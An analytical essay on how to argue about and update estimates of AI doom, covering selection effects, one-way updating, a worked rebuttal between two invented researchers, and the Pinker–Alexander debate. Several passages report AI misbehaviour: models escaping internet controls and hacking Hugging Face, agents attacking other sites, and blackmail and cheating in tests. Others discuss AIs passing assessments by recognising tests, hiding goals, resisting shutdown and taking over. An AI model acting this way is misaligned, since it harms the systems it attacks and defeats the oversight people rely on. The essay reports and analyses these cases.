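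He quotes colleagues from his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compare this to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it. The defenders have an answer to every common objection, and most of their opponents have never heard those answers. Similarly, someone who thinks the chance of doom is one in a million won't spend years arguing about it. His reasons would probably be weak, but they might be much better if he had worked on them for as long as the other side has.

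Sempere also reports that people worried about AI have told him that each newcomer rejects their view for a different reason, and that they can answer each newcomer individually. He thinks the newcomers could still be right. One person with one objection may lose to an expert with twenty prepared answers, even if all the objections together would outweigh the expert's case.

Statisticians know the general problem well. *Strategic Sample Selection*, by the economists Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, gives the example of a new treatment that only the healthiest patients take. Good outcomes become more common, but each one is weaker evidence that the treatment works.

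Suppose each attempt to argue for doom has a 50% chance of producing a convincing argument if doom is coming, and a 25% chance if it isn't. A reader whose P(doom) is 20% sees five convincing arguments. If people made only five attempts, the likelihood ratio is 2⁵ = 32, and she should update to 89%. If they made twenty attempts and showed her five that worked, she knows only that at least five did. The chance of that is 99% if doom is coming and 59% if it isn't, so the ratio is 1.7, and she should update to 30%. If she then learns that the other fifteen attempts failed, the likelihood ratio for the full record is nearly 14 to 1 in favour of safety.

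Nobody can count attempts like this in real life, but a critic can ask which arguments the defenders of a high P(doom) have tried and given up, and whether someone equally able has spent about as long trying to refute the ones that remain.

Sempere's post includes some good objections to his own argument. The same pattern would appear if the worried community were right. Biologists have a great many replies to creationists that most creationists don't know. New scientific theories also start with a few committed supporters and little organised opposition. One of his colleagues suggests that a better sign is which way people move as they learn more. As we saw, people closer to the subject tend to be more worried, but it's unclear whether studying it made them so. Sempere is suspicious of one version of this, in which people become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. He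 says that taking people out of their normal surroundings makes many beliefs more persuasive, "not just true ones".

Who went looking for an argument, and why, matters when her evidence is that the argument seems convincing and she can't find a flaw, but not when she can check every step herself. Sempere compares this to his experience with Thomas Aquinas's proofs of God's existence, which he took a while to understand and then a while longer to see through.

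The imbalance is probably smaller now than in 2023. Belrose and Pope, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Barnett and his co-founders have published detailed arguments against high estimates, and AI companies have an interest in finding reassuring arguments. Evidence from incidents is also subject to selection effects, because journalists report an AI breaking into something but not the millions of uneventful conversations.

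Sempere also discounts the arguments because people developed many of them while imagining a mathematically perfect reasoner or a program that rewrites its own rules, and he isn't sure which of their worries apply to systems like today's. Long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts can go wrong even when every step looks sound. His example is a land value tax, which in theory distorts nobody's decisions but in practice can, because someone has to measure what the land is worth.

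He still puts doom at about 10%, and says that 70% or 80% or more within our lifetimes is "probably just incorrect". Selection by itself supports his doubts about the high estimates better than it supports his own 10%. It is a reason to move every ratio closer to 1, which weakens any argument that needs a large ratio, but it doesn't show how far to move them.

### Updating in one direction only

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. If the woman had led a bad life, she was guilty. If she had led a good one, this also proved her guilt, because witches try to seem virtuous. Fear in prison counted against her, and so did calm. Yudkowsky tells this story in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an early LessWrong essay, to explain a rule that critics now use against him. For any observation E,

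P(D) = P(D given E) × P(E) + P(D given not E) × P(not E).

Today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later estimates, so if seeing E would raise it, not seeing E must lower it.

Suppose someone whose P(doom) is 80% is waiting for the results of a safety test on a new AI. She thinks the test has a 60% chance of finding serious deception if doom is coming, and a 40% chance if it isn't. She should go up to 86% if the test finds deception and down to 73% if it doesn't. If she plans to say "as I expected" in the first case and "it's hiding something" in the second, and to stay at 80% or above either way, she is reasoning like Spee's witch-hunters.

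In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) recalls a worried person saying in 2018, more or less, that observations could make him more worried but only theoretical arguments could reassure him. Carlsmith grants that the remark was casual, but points out that if some observations could make him more worried, others must be able to reassure him.

The rule is easy to misuse. It allows people to expect to become more worried, as long as a small chance of a large fall in their estimate balances a large chance of a small rise. Carlsmith gives an example from before GPT-6 existed. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly smart, and you would put doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. It will probably rise by 8 points, to 50%, but there is a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points, to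 10%.

People with low estimates can also expect to get more worried for a while. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. After a mile without a sign, it will be 10%, a rise you can expect from the start. But if your estimate is 50% at that point, either you have seen other evidence or your 8% was wrong.

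In a discussion of attempts to predict AI by comparing its computing needs with the brain's, Yudkowsky wrote that after learning about a subject he had sometimes realised that almost any specific fact would have moved him in the same direction. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* shows that this is consistent with the rule, provided he changes his estimate before learning the facts. A commenter on the post gives the example of planning a project. Any particular setback would make you expect it to finish later, and you know there will probably be some setback, so you should already expect it to finish late. Similarly, someone who expects every new detail about AI to alarm her should raise her estimate now, rather than each time she learns an alarming detail she expected.

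Carlsmith found this mistake in his own report. His estimates of 5% for doom and 65% for strategic AI by 2070 implied that if such AI arrived, he would think the chance of catastrophe was only about 8%. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate of doom.

The easiest way to detect one-way updating is to have people write down, before a result comes in, what they will believe after each possible outcome. Soares and his critics can ask this of each other.

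### Whether good behaviour from weak systems counts

Most AIs behave well most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is weak evidence, because developers trained the AI "over and over and over" until it talked like a friendly assistant. They expect an AI with strange goals to be helpful in ordinary conditions too. Barnett and colleagues reply that this makes the theory unfalsifiable. They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't predict that AIs this capable would be so easy to make friendly, but claim afterwards that their view was always compatible with it.

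The defence is coherent. Some dangers give no warning, and if weak AIs are equally likely to behave well whether or not AI will lead to doom, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their good behaviour shouldn't lower the estimate or raise it. Someone who predicted that weak AIs would be friendly therefore can't count their friendliness as evidence for her theory of doom if the optimists predicted it too.

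A pessimist who gives no weight to the friendly conversations also can't give any to the blackmail and the cheating. If good behaviour on some occasion is exactly as likely in both worlds, then so is bad behaviour, because the two probabilities add up to 100% in each world.

She can give good and bad results unequal weight, though. Suppose an AI in a certain kind of test behaves badly 2% of the time if alignment is very hard and 0.2% of the time if it is manageable. One bad result then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of "very hard", while one good result has a ratio of 0.98, which is very weak evidence for "manageable". So Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat one blackmailing AI as much more important than one polite one. But about 127 independent good results would cancel the bad one. A million conversations with one model provide far less evidence than a million independent results,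 because the same training shaped all of them, but they still provide some.

Barnett and colleagues are right that compatibility with the evidence isn't enough. Suppose that ten years ago Soares would have given a 50% chance that AIs this capable would behave as well as they do now, and an optimist would have given 90%. The likelihood ratio is 0.56, which would lower a P(doom) of 95% to 91%. That is far from a refutation, but five independent surprises of the same size would lower it from 95% to 50%. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because almost nobody on either side wrote down probabilities at the time.

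### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Both sides have had more to argue about since July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

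Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, calls this a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. He thinks we should expect this when companies train AIs to complete tasks and not just to predict text. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists later cases in which agents attacked a wiki, a gym's booking site and a government health site. None of these attacks did significant damage, but 80,000 Hours warns that more capable systems might.

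If alignment is very hard, incidents like these were very likely by now (say, 90%). How likely they were if alignment is manageable depends on what "manageable" means. Someone who takes it to mean that AIs have roughly the intended goals from the start should be surprised by the incidents, and might say 30%. Someone who takes it to mean that AIs go wrong and people fix them might say 75%, particularly when a company reduces the safeguards on AIs that it has asked to hack. Two honest readers can therefore get likelihood ratios of 3 and 1.2 from the same incidents.

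How people respond to an incident is also evidence. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to information about the incident. Two were from the research group METR and one was from Redwood Research, and they published a 91-page report. This should make anyone who expects companies to hide their near-misses at least a little less confident. So a single incident can make both misalignment and a human response to it look more likely.

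Alignment assessments are usually evidence for a lower P(doom). Apollo Research found no "egregious misalignment" in Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and optimists can fairly say that this result was more likely if alignment is manageable. How much more likely depends on whether a badly misaligned AI would have failed the assessment. Readers who think such an AI would often recognise a test and behave well will put the likelihood ratio close to 1, while those who think serious misalignment would show up somewhere in an AI that capable will put it well below 1. They could settle part of this disagreement by planting a known fault in a model and seeing how often the assessors find it.

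Developers are also starting to use AIs to look for alignment failures in other AIs and try to correct them. Suppose one of these automated researchers greatly reduces a known fault, such as flattery. An optimist will see a method that improves as AI does. A pessimist will answer that flattery is easy to measure, so an AI can try thousands of remedies and keep the best one, while nobody can measure how well a remedy works on goals that an AI is hiding. In her view, this success was almost as likely if alignment is very hard as if it isn't. She would find that much harder to argue if the remedy also removed faults that the automated researcher had never seen.

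The table gives both readers illustrative probabilities for each piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Worried reader: if very hard | Worried reader: if manageable | Ratio | Hopeful reader: if very hard | Hopeful reader: if manageable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents act outside their authorised scope | 90% | 30% | 3 | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| An assessment finds nothing egregious | 85% | 90% | 0.94 | 45% | 90% | 0.5 |
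| An automated researcher reduces a known fault | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| All three, if independent | | | 2.5 | | | 0.3 |

If both readers began with a 20% chance that alignment is very hard, the worried one is now at 39% and the hopeful one at 7%. Both saw the same events and followed Bayes' rule, but they moved in opposite directions. They could make progress by comparing the table's rows. They disagree most about whether a manageable world would have incidents like July's and whether a misaligned AI would pass an assessment, and researchers can investigate both questions.

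These are estimates of how hard alignment is, not of doom. Suppose both readers put doom at 90% if alignment is very hard and 5% if it is manageable. Both then started with a P(doom) of 22%. The worried reader is now at 38%, and the hopeful one is at 11%. More evidence that alignment is hard could not take either of them above 90% unless they also raised their estimate of how likely doom is if alignment is very hard. The worried reader's combined ratio of 2.5 is also far below the 76 she would need to go from 20% to 95% confidence that alignment is very hard. Someone who is 95% confident must therefore be relying mainly on her prior or on the theoretical arguments, and a critic who disputes only the recent incidents will barely affect her estimate.

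### Critics who hardly update

A critic can start with a very low prior and then give the arguments almost no weight. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that "requires extraordinary evidence". In odds terms this is correct, since someone who starts at 0.1% needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach 50%. But a ratio of only 50 would still take her to nearly 5%, and she would be wrong to stay at 0.1% just because nobody had proved the case.

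In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner starts his own update at 13%, a figure from the prediction market Manifold. He ignores arguments that come as long lists of claims, because he could write an equally long list of reasons for optimism. He gives all the rest together one "bit" of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2, because he thinks most of them restate one point, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things. He says this takes him from 13% to 30%, but a ratio of 2 takes him only to 23%, and reaching 30% would need a ratio of nearly 3.

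Zoellner is careful about double counting, and his 13% may already include these arguments, as he half admits. But ignoring a list means giving it a ratio of exactly 1, and a bad list can contain a good argument. He also wants any argument that would change his mind to fit into a sentence or two. One commenter replies that an argument's length depends mostly on how much the reader already accepts, and that many of the details in a long argument don't all have to be true for its conclusion to hold. Another agrees that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad, but says that the arguments for survival are "equally incomplete and bad". If that is right, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the prior, which this commenter puts at about 50%.

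Evidence can also count against low estimates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander remembers sceptics saying that AI could be dangerous only if someone "magically" got billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies then got it by ordinary means. A sceptic who relied on that obstacle should update, though mainly on whether anyone will build superintelligence rather than on whether it would be misaligned. Likewise, if Louadi counts the absence of autonomous, strategic AI up to 2025 as evidence against doom, he has to count the agents of July 2026 as at least some evidence for it.

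Carlsmith gives a limit that makes such failures easier to spot. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that new evidence will multiply their estimate by x. The reviewer who gave Carlsmith's argument 0.00002% should therefore see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever finding evidence that would raise that estimate to 0.2%. Carlsmith also imagines a sceptic who stays below 0.1% because no leading journal has published the case for doom. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and would then go above 1%, she should already be above 0.1%. The limit also applies to someone at 99.99%, who should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

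Carlsmith warns against using this limit to defend an old estimate. Suppose the reviewer at 0.00002% sees several frightening demonstrations and now finds 20% reasonable. By his earlier estimate, he had at most a one in a million chance of ever reaching 20%. He could conclude that he is overreacting, but a careless earlier estimate is much more likely. Carlsmith advises him to "just say oops" and update. He gives the same advice to people who are nearly certain of doom and then see signs of hope.

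## What an adequate rebuttal contains

A critic who finds a fault in the case for a high estimate must decide which conclusion it supports: that nobody has shown the number to be right, that the number is too high, or that the person who holds it is irrational. These conclusions need very different support, but people switch between them within a single argument.

### Three conclusions a critic may draw

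The criticism **"you have not shown it"** needs only one gap in the public argument. If the comparison between training and evolution doesn't hold, and nothing else in Yudkowsky and Soares's book supports the premise about goals, then the book hasn't established the claim in its title. Harms thinks this complaint misses the point, because the book's thesis is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by modern methods, not that readers should believe this with more than 90% confidence. He calls inconclusive evidence "a problem with your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves". He is right that a claim can be true before anyone has shown it, but the gap still gives a reader who has only the book a good reason to keep her probability below 95%, though it doesn't tell her how far below.

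A critic who says "your number is too high" has to name a fault, say how big it is, and give the number that results from correcting it. For example, the critic might say, "You counted one argument twice. The second copy multiplied your odds by seven, and without it your 98% becomes 87.5%." A critic who leaves out the size may have found a mistake that changes the estimate by only half a percentage point.

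**"You are irrational to hold it."** To show this, the critic also needs to know the other person's prior and evidence, because almost any estimate is coherent with some prior. He can sometimes do without them, for instance if her numbers contradict each other or she refuses to update on something she had called unlikely. He can also argue from what she already believes. Harms does this with Bentham's Bulldog, pointing out that he is far more confident of survival than people he respects, such as Alexander and Lifland. Without asking him to adopt MIRI's pessimism, Harms argues that "according to his own lights" he should be closer to the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk at about 10%.

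Each side tends to say the burden of proof lies with the other. A workable rule is that anyone who wants to change someone's mind must give that person a reason. Soares must therefore give the public an argument for his estimate, and a critic who wants him to lower it must identify a flaw in that argument. A critic who says only "you have not shown it" doesn't need to offer an estimate, but can't then act as if the probability of doom were zero, because zero is also an estimate.

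In a courtroom, the burden of proof is a rule about what to do. A jury may acquit a man it thinks is 80% likely to be guilty, because it considers convicting an innocent man worse than freeing a guilty one. Its verdict doesn't lower the chance that he did it. Likewise, Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that the burden falls on people who want to restrict AI is about what policy to adopt, and it doesn't lower the probability of doom.

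### Evidence the critic has not seen

Harms points out that critics don't know the years of work behind Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. This is a strong reply to the charge of irrationality, because a critic who has read only one short book can't rule out that 95% is a sensible conclusion from that work.

The same defence gives other people very little reason to agree with them. Suppose Soares's experience gives him a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of doom. An outsider who starts at 20% would rise to 83% if she had the same experience. But she has learned only that a man who worked on the problem for years came away convinced. She might think there is a 90% chance of that if doom is coming and 60% if it isn't, since people who devote their careers to a danger tend to believe in it. Her likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and she rises to 27%.

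Others with similar experience have drawn milder conclusions. Christiano also worked on alignment for years, and he puts the chance of a takeover at 22%. Either Soares has seen something that Christiano hasn't, or they weigh the same failures differently, and an outsider can't tell which. LeCun, who has built neural networks for decades, could also appeal to private experience to defend his estimate of less than 0.01%. A reader who defers to such experience would have to believe both Soares and LeCun.

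Soares could turn much of this evidence into a public argument by writing down which approaches he tried, what he expected of each and why it failed. Readers could then check whether the failures have many causes or only one. Until he does, critics can fairly call his 95% estimate unproven, but they won't have shown that he is irrational to hold it.

### A criticism from start to finish

Suppose an alignment researcher, Ruth, puts P(doom) by 2100 at 95%, and a critic, Omar, thinks this is too high. The figures are invented.

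Omar begins by writing down Ruth's view and showing it to her. His draft says that AI will crave power and turn on its makers. Ruth rejects this because she doesn't expect AI to crave power or bear people any ill will. They agree on another wording: by 2100, a superintelligence with aims nobody intended will probably kill everyone or take control for good, because people are in the way of whatever it is doing. Ruth adds that people could also cause doom by misusing AI, but she left this out because it could add at most 5 percentage points to her estimate.

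They then write out the steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

- Somebody builds superintelligence by 2100 (99%).
- At least one such system has deadly aims in spite of all alignment work (98%).
- Nobody stops it in time (99%).
- It can defeat humanity (99%).

These multiply to 95%. When Omar asks where the 98% came from, Ruth says she started at 50% and then heard two arguments, the comparison with evolution and the count of possible aims. She gave each a likelihood ratio of 7, which raised her odds from even to 49 to 1, or 98%.

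Omar disputes the third step. Ruth's 99% leaves a 1% chance for all kinds of rescue combined, yet she expects weaker systems to misbehave first. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, reports that OpenAI decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns, about two months after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. This shows that a company will sometimes stop, though one company holding back one model is far less than a lasting worldwide halt. Omar estimates a 60% chance of an unmistakable warning before the deadly system arrives, and a 30% chance that people then stop until it is safe to go on. That makes an 18% chance of a rescue, so he lowers the step to 82%, which reduces the total to 79%.

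He then points out that Ruth's two arguments share the assumption that training doesn't reliably pick the intended aims. The count of aims adds little for someone already persuaded by the evolution comparison, so he gives it a factor of 1.5 instead of 7. Her odds on the second step become 10.5 to 1, or 91%, and the total falls to 73%.

Finally, Omar asks whether her figures already account for the chance that the argument is unsound. Ruth says they don't. He gives the corrected argument an 80% chance of being sound and would put the probability of doom at 30% if it were unsound, which brings the total to 65%.

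| What Omar changes | Ruth's figure | Omar's figure | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops it in time | 99% | 82% | 79% |
| Weight of the second argument about aims | 7 | 1.5 | 73% |
| Trust in the whole argument | 100% | 80% | 65% |

These inputs are rough, so he also works out a range. For the low end, he assumes a 70% chance of a warning and a 40% chance that a halt follows it. He also assumes that the second argument adds nothing, and he trusts the rest at 70% with a fallback of 10%. The total is 46%. For the high end, he uses 50% for the warning, 20% for the halt, a ratio of 2 for the second argument, and 90% trust with a fallback of 50%, which gives 79%. He tells Ruth that her number should be about 65%, with a range of 46% to 79%.

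Ruth replies that Omar's lower figures leave room for misuse to matter, and she gives it a 10% chance in futures where no misaligned AI wins. Omar accepts this, which raises his own total to 67%. She also reminds him that the third step assumes all alignment work has failed. A system that got past all of that work probably had predecessors that looked safe, so a clear warning is less likely than he thinks, and a single country could break a halt. She puts the step at 90%.

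She concedes the double count, but she now mentions for the first time that she has spent six years trying and failing to make training pick one aim over another. She describes the experiments and gives them a likelihood ratio of 2, which puts the second step at about 95%. She also accepts a 10% chance that her argument is unsound, in which case she would still put doom at 50%, so her new total is 82%.

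So the figures Ruth chose herself have lowered her estimate by 13 points, and it is no longer high. Of the 15 points still between them, about five come from their disagreement over the chance of stopping the AI, seven from how far they trust the argument and what they would believe without it, and three from Ruth's six years of experiments. Those experiments can't restore her old estimate, because even if they made it certain that the AI would have deadly aims, her other figures would limit her estimate to 85%.

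Omar has shown that 95% was too high, but not that 67% is right or that AI is safe. He also hasn't shown that Ruth is irrational, since she changed her mind when he found a mistake.

### Bensinger's question to Sempere

Real exchanges seldom get this far. In the post discussed earlier, Sempere complained that he kept seeing worried people respond more or less well to a reason why AI might not be an existential risk, then treat their answer as permission to be maximally sure of doom. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI with Soares, asked Sempere for an example of such an answer that was wrong. He also asked whether Sempere was accusing him or Soares of this black-and-white thinking, and if so why.

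The request was fair, because a complaint about a pattern doesn't identify a premise to defend. But Sempere could have been right without being able to name a wrong answer. If an objection would have lowered a premise's probability from 90% to 60%, refuting the objection puts it back at 90%. Someone who raises it to 99% has made a mistake even though every answer she gave was correct. To make that criticism, Sempere needed an example of a person who had raised a probability too far, with the figures before and after.

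Sempere reread Soares's list of requirements for survival and objected that Soares doesn't argue for them. That objection supports only the criticism that Soares has not made his case. Sempere went further on one point. Soares had cited the American government's response to COVID as a sign that governments would handle AI badly, and Sempere replied that the Department of Defense would probably be in charge and seemed much more competent, citing its apparent ability to block exports of chip-making equipment to China.

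Sempere's point is the beginning of a proper rebuttal because it identifies an input and gives a reason to change it, but it lacks an estimate of how large the change should be. In the earlier illustration, each of Soares's three groups of requirements has a 90% chance of being met in a competent world and a 10% chance in an incompetent one. If the chance of competence is 10%, the chance of doom is 93%. If Sempere's point doubled the chance of competence to 20%, the chance of doom would fall to 85%. An argument about one government department could therefore bring Soares's estimate below 90% if it justified that doubling. But export controls are fairly weak evidence that officials would cope with a superintelligence, as Soares could reasonably reply.

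### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI risk, with a bet to be settled by an audience vote. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he considers such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and asked whether bets should instead be about predictions people can verify. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous".

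Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his much longer second reply, gives Alexander's range as one in five to one in three, so the two were never arguing about a high estimate. Completely refuting Alexander would remove much of the support for Soares's 95% but would not refute it. "Preposterous" is also hard to turn into a number. In an earlier statement that Cowen posted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker accused people worried about AI of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". He was objecting to a chain of steps without identifying which step is dubious or how dubious it is.

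Pinker makes a better argument in his open letter. In the passage that Alexander quotes in reply, Pinker objects that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He says that any real intelligence is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting.

This is two objections. The first is that if intelligence isn't one quantity, perhaps nobody will build a machine that beats people at nearly everything. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if the word's meaning is unclear in borderline cases, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human level. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark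 scores. He also recalls a spoof paper arguing that machines can never be bigger than people because size isn't one quantity either, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

That seems to answer the first objection. Alexander also points out that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures, and they did. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. He should therefore raise his probability that somebody will build superintelligence, though he needn't change his view of what it would do.

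The cruise ship example doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments, which concerns whether a superintelligence could win. His point is much the same as the objection about slow laboratories discussed earlier, and it deserves some weight.

IT之家 also reports Pinker's long-standing objection that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. A commenter on *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* quotes his phrase about a tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination" and says Pinker hasn't understood the other side. The commenter has a point, because Ruth would have rejected that wording too. The worry is that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, not that an AI would enjoy power. Pinker could address the goals premise directly, in a form she would recognise, by arguing, as the Bulldog does, that training needn't give AIs unlimited goals.

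The table shows how each objection could change an estimate of 25%, which is within Alexander's range. The sizes of the changes are illustrative, since neither man gives any.

| Pinker's objection | What it bears on | If he is right | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is not one quantity | whether anyone builds superintelligence | 90% falls to 60% | 17% |
| Knowledge needs experiments | whether it could win | 80% falls to 50% | 16% |
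| Intelligence is not a wish to dominate | whether its aims are deadly | falls by half | 13% |
| The paperclip story is absurd | one scenario among many | loses one point | 24% |
| Talk of doom does not help | no premise | no change | 25% |

The first three together would bring 25% down to about 5%, which would rebut Alexander's number. The paperclip story, in which an AI turns everything, including people, into paperclips, is only an illustration. So is the passage that opens Pinker's second reply, which comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write. The passage describes an AI that infects nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Any story that detailed is unlikely to come true as written, so showing that it won't lowers the estimated risk very little.

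Hollis Robbins's satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), quotes Pinker as calling such probabilities "moods with decimal points". If he means this as Narayanan and Kapoor do, the criticism applies to low estimates as much as to Alexander's.

Some objections don't bear on any premise. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* says its counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". Others accuse AI companies of talking up the risk of extinction to raise their share prices or keep out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Even if the accusation were true, it would affect only whether to take those leaders' word, just as Yudkowsky's track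 record affects only whether to take his.

### The same test for very low estimates

The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan accepts that AI systems are powerful. But in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, a conversation with Yascha Mounk, he ranks extinction by AI alongside the possibility that "aliens might land tomorrow". He says he can't rule out extinction by AI, and that people believe in it mainly because of science fiction.

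Kaplan may only mean that the risk is small. If he means the comparison literally, his figure can hardly be above one in a million. Suppose he gave 90% to somebody building superintelligence. The other three steps in Ruth's list would then have to multiply to about one in 900,000, or roughly 1% each. He would have to be 99% sure of each of three claims: that such systems won't have deadly aims, that people would stop one that did, and that it would lose if they didn't stop it. The history of science fiction doesn't support any of these claims. It explains why people find the idea familiar, but they would find it just as familiar if it were true.

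Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* offers a quick way to dismiss the argument for doom, which is to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible it sounds. AI might design a deadly virus, but it might also design a universal vaccine. The vaccine does bear on a premise, because it would make a virus less likely to kill everyone, but the rest of the argument is about AI's benefits. AI can also save humanity only from something that would otherwise have destroyed it. If all other dangers together have a 3% chance of doing so this century, the chance that AI saves humanity is at most 3%, while its chance of destroying humanity has no such limit.

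A reader can object that Kaplan and Persuasion haven't shown the risk to be negligible. To argue that either one's estimate is too low, she would first need a specific estimate from them, and would then have to identify a fault, its size and the result, as Omar had to.

### When the number matters for action

Many people who reject 95% still want governments to act. Alexander reports that in the latest survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 10%, and 72% said that safety research should have a higher priority. The Bulldog thinks the world should be doing "a lot more to stop AI catastrophe". According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. Robbins's fictional Ayn Rand complains that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous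 and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

Whether the estimate matters depends on how much harm the measure does. Suppose a measure removes a fifth of the risk, whatever the risk is. If it does a thousandth as much harm as doom, it is worth having at any P(doom) above 0.5%. If it does a hundredth as much harm, the threshold is 5%, and if it does a twentieth as much, 25%. Someone at 10% and someone at 95% should agree on the first two measures and disagree only about the third. Alexander's range includes the 25% threshold, so it would be worth working out whether he means one in five or one in three. He supports slowing AI down by international agreement, and whether that is worth it at 20% depends mostly on how much harm the delay would do.

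*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argued, when few people took the danger seriously, that even a small probability of AI catastrophe justifies spending something on the problem. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why he doesn't fully agree with Yudkowsky's scenario. He uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest risk of existential catastrophe that a person would accept. Anyone whose limit is 5% should refuse the gamble at 10% as firmly as at 95%, so the dispute over high estimates doesn't affect that decision.

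The dispute matters a lot when the remedy is itself dangerous. Suppose a ban that countries enforce by threatening war would halve the risk from AI but add a ten-point risk of a catastrophe as bad as doom. If P(doom) is 95%, the ban removes more than 47 points of AI risk and is clearly worth it. If P(doom) is 10%, it removes only five points and makes things worse. People who propose a measure like this need to show that the risk is above 20%, not just that AI could be dangerous.

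A person's P(doom) also affects which work looks most promising. The Bulldog worries that near-certainty teaches readers to "just try to ban it, everything else is futile". Harms calls this strange, since MIRI has long done alignment research and he does it every day. But the worry has some basis in arithmetic. Suppose a research programme improves the odds of survival by a tenth. For someone whose P(doom) is 50%, that raises the chance of survival by 2.4 percentage points. For someone at 95%, it adds only about half a point, so she has more reason to look for something that would change the situation altogether, such as a ban. She still has no reason to give up on the research, because if doom means extinction, half a percentage point saves about 40 million lives on average.
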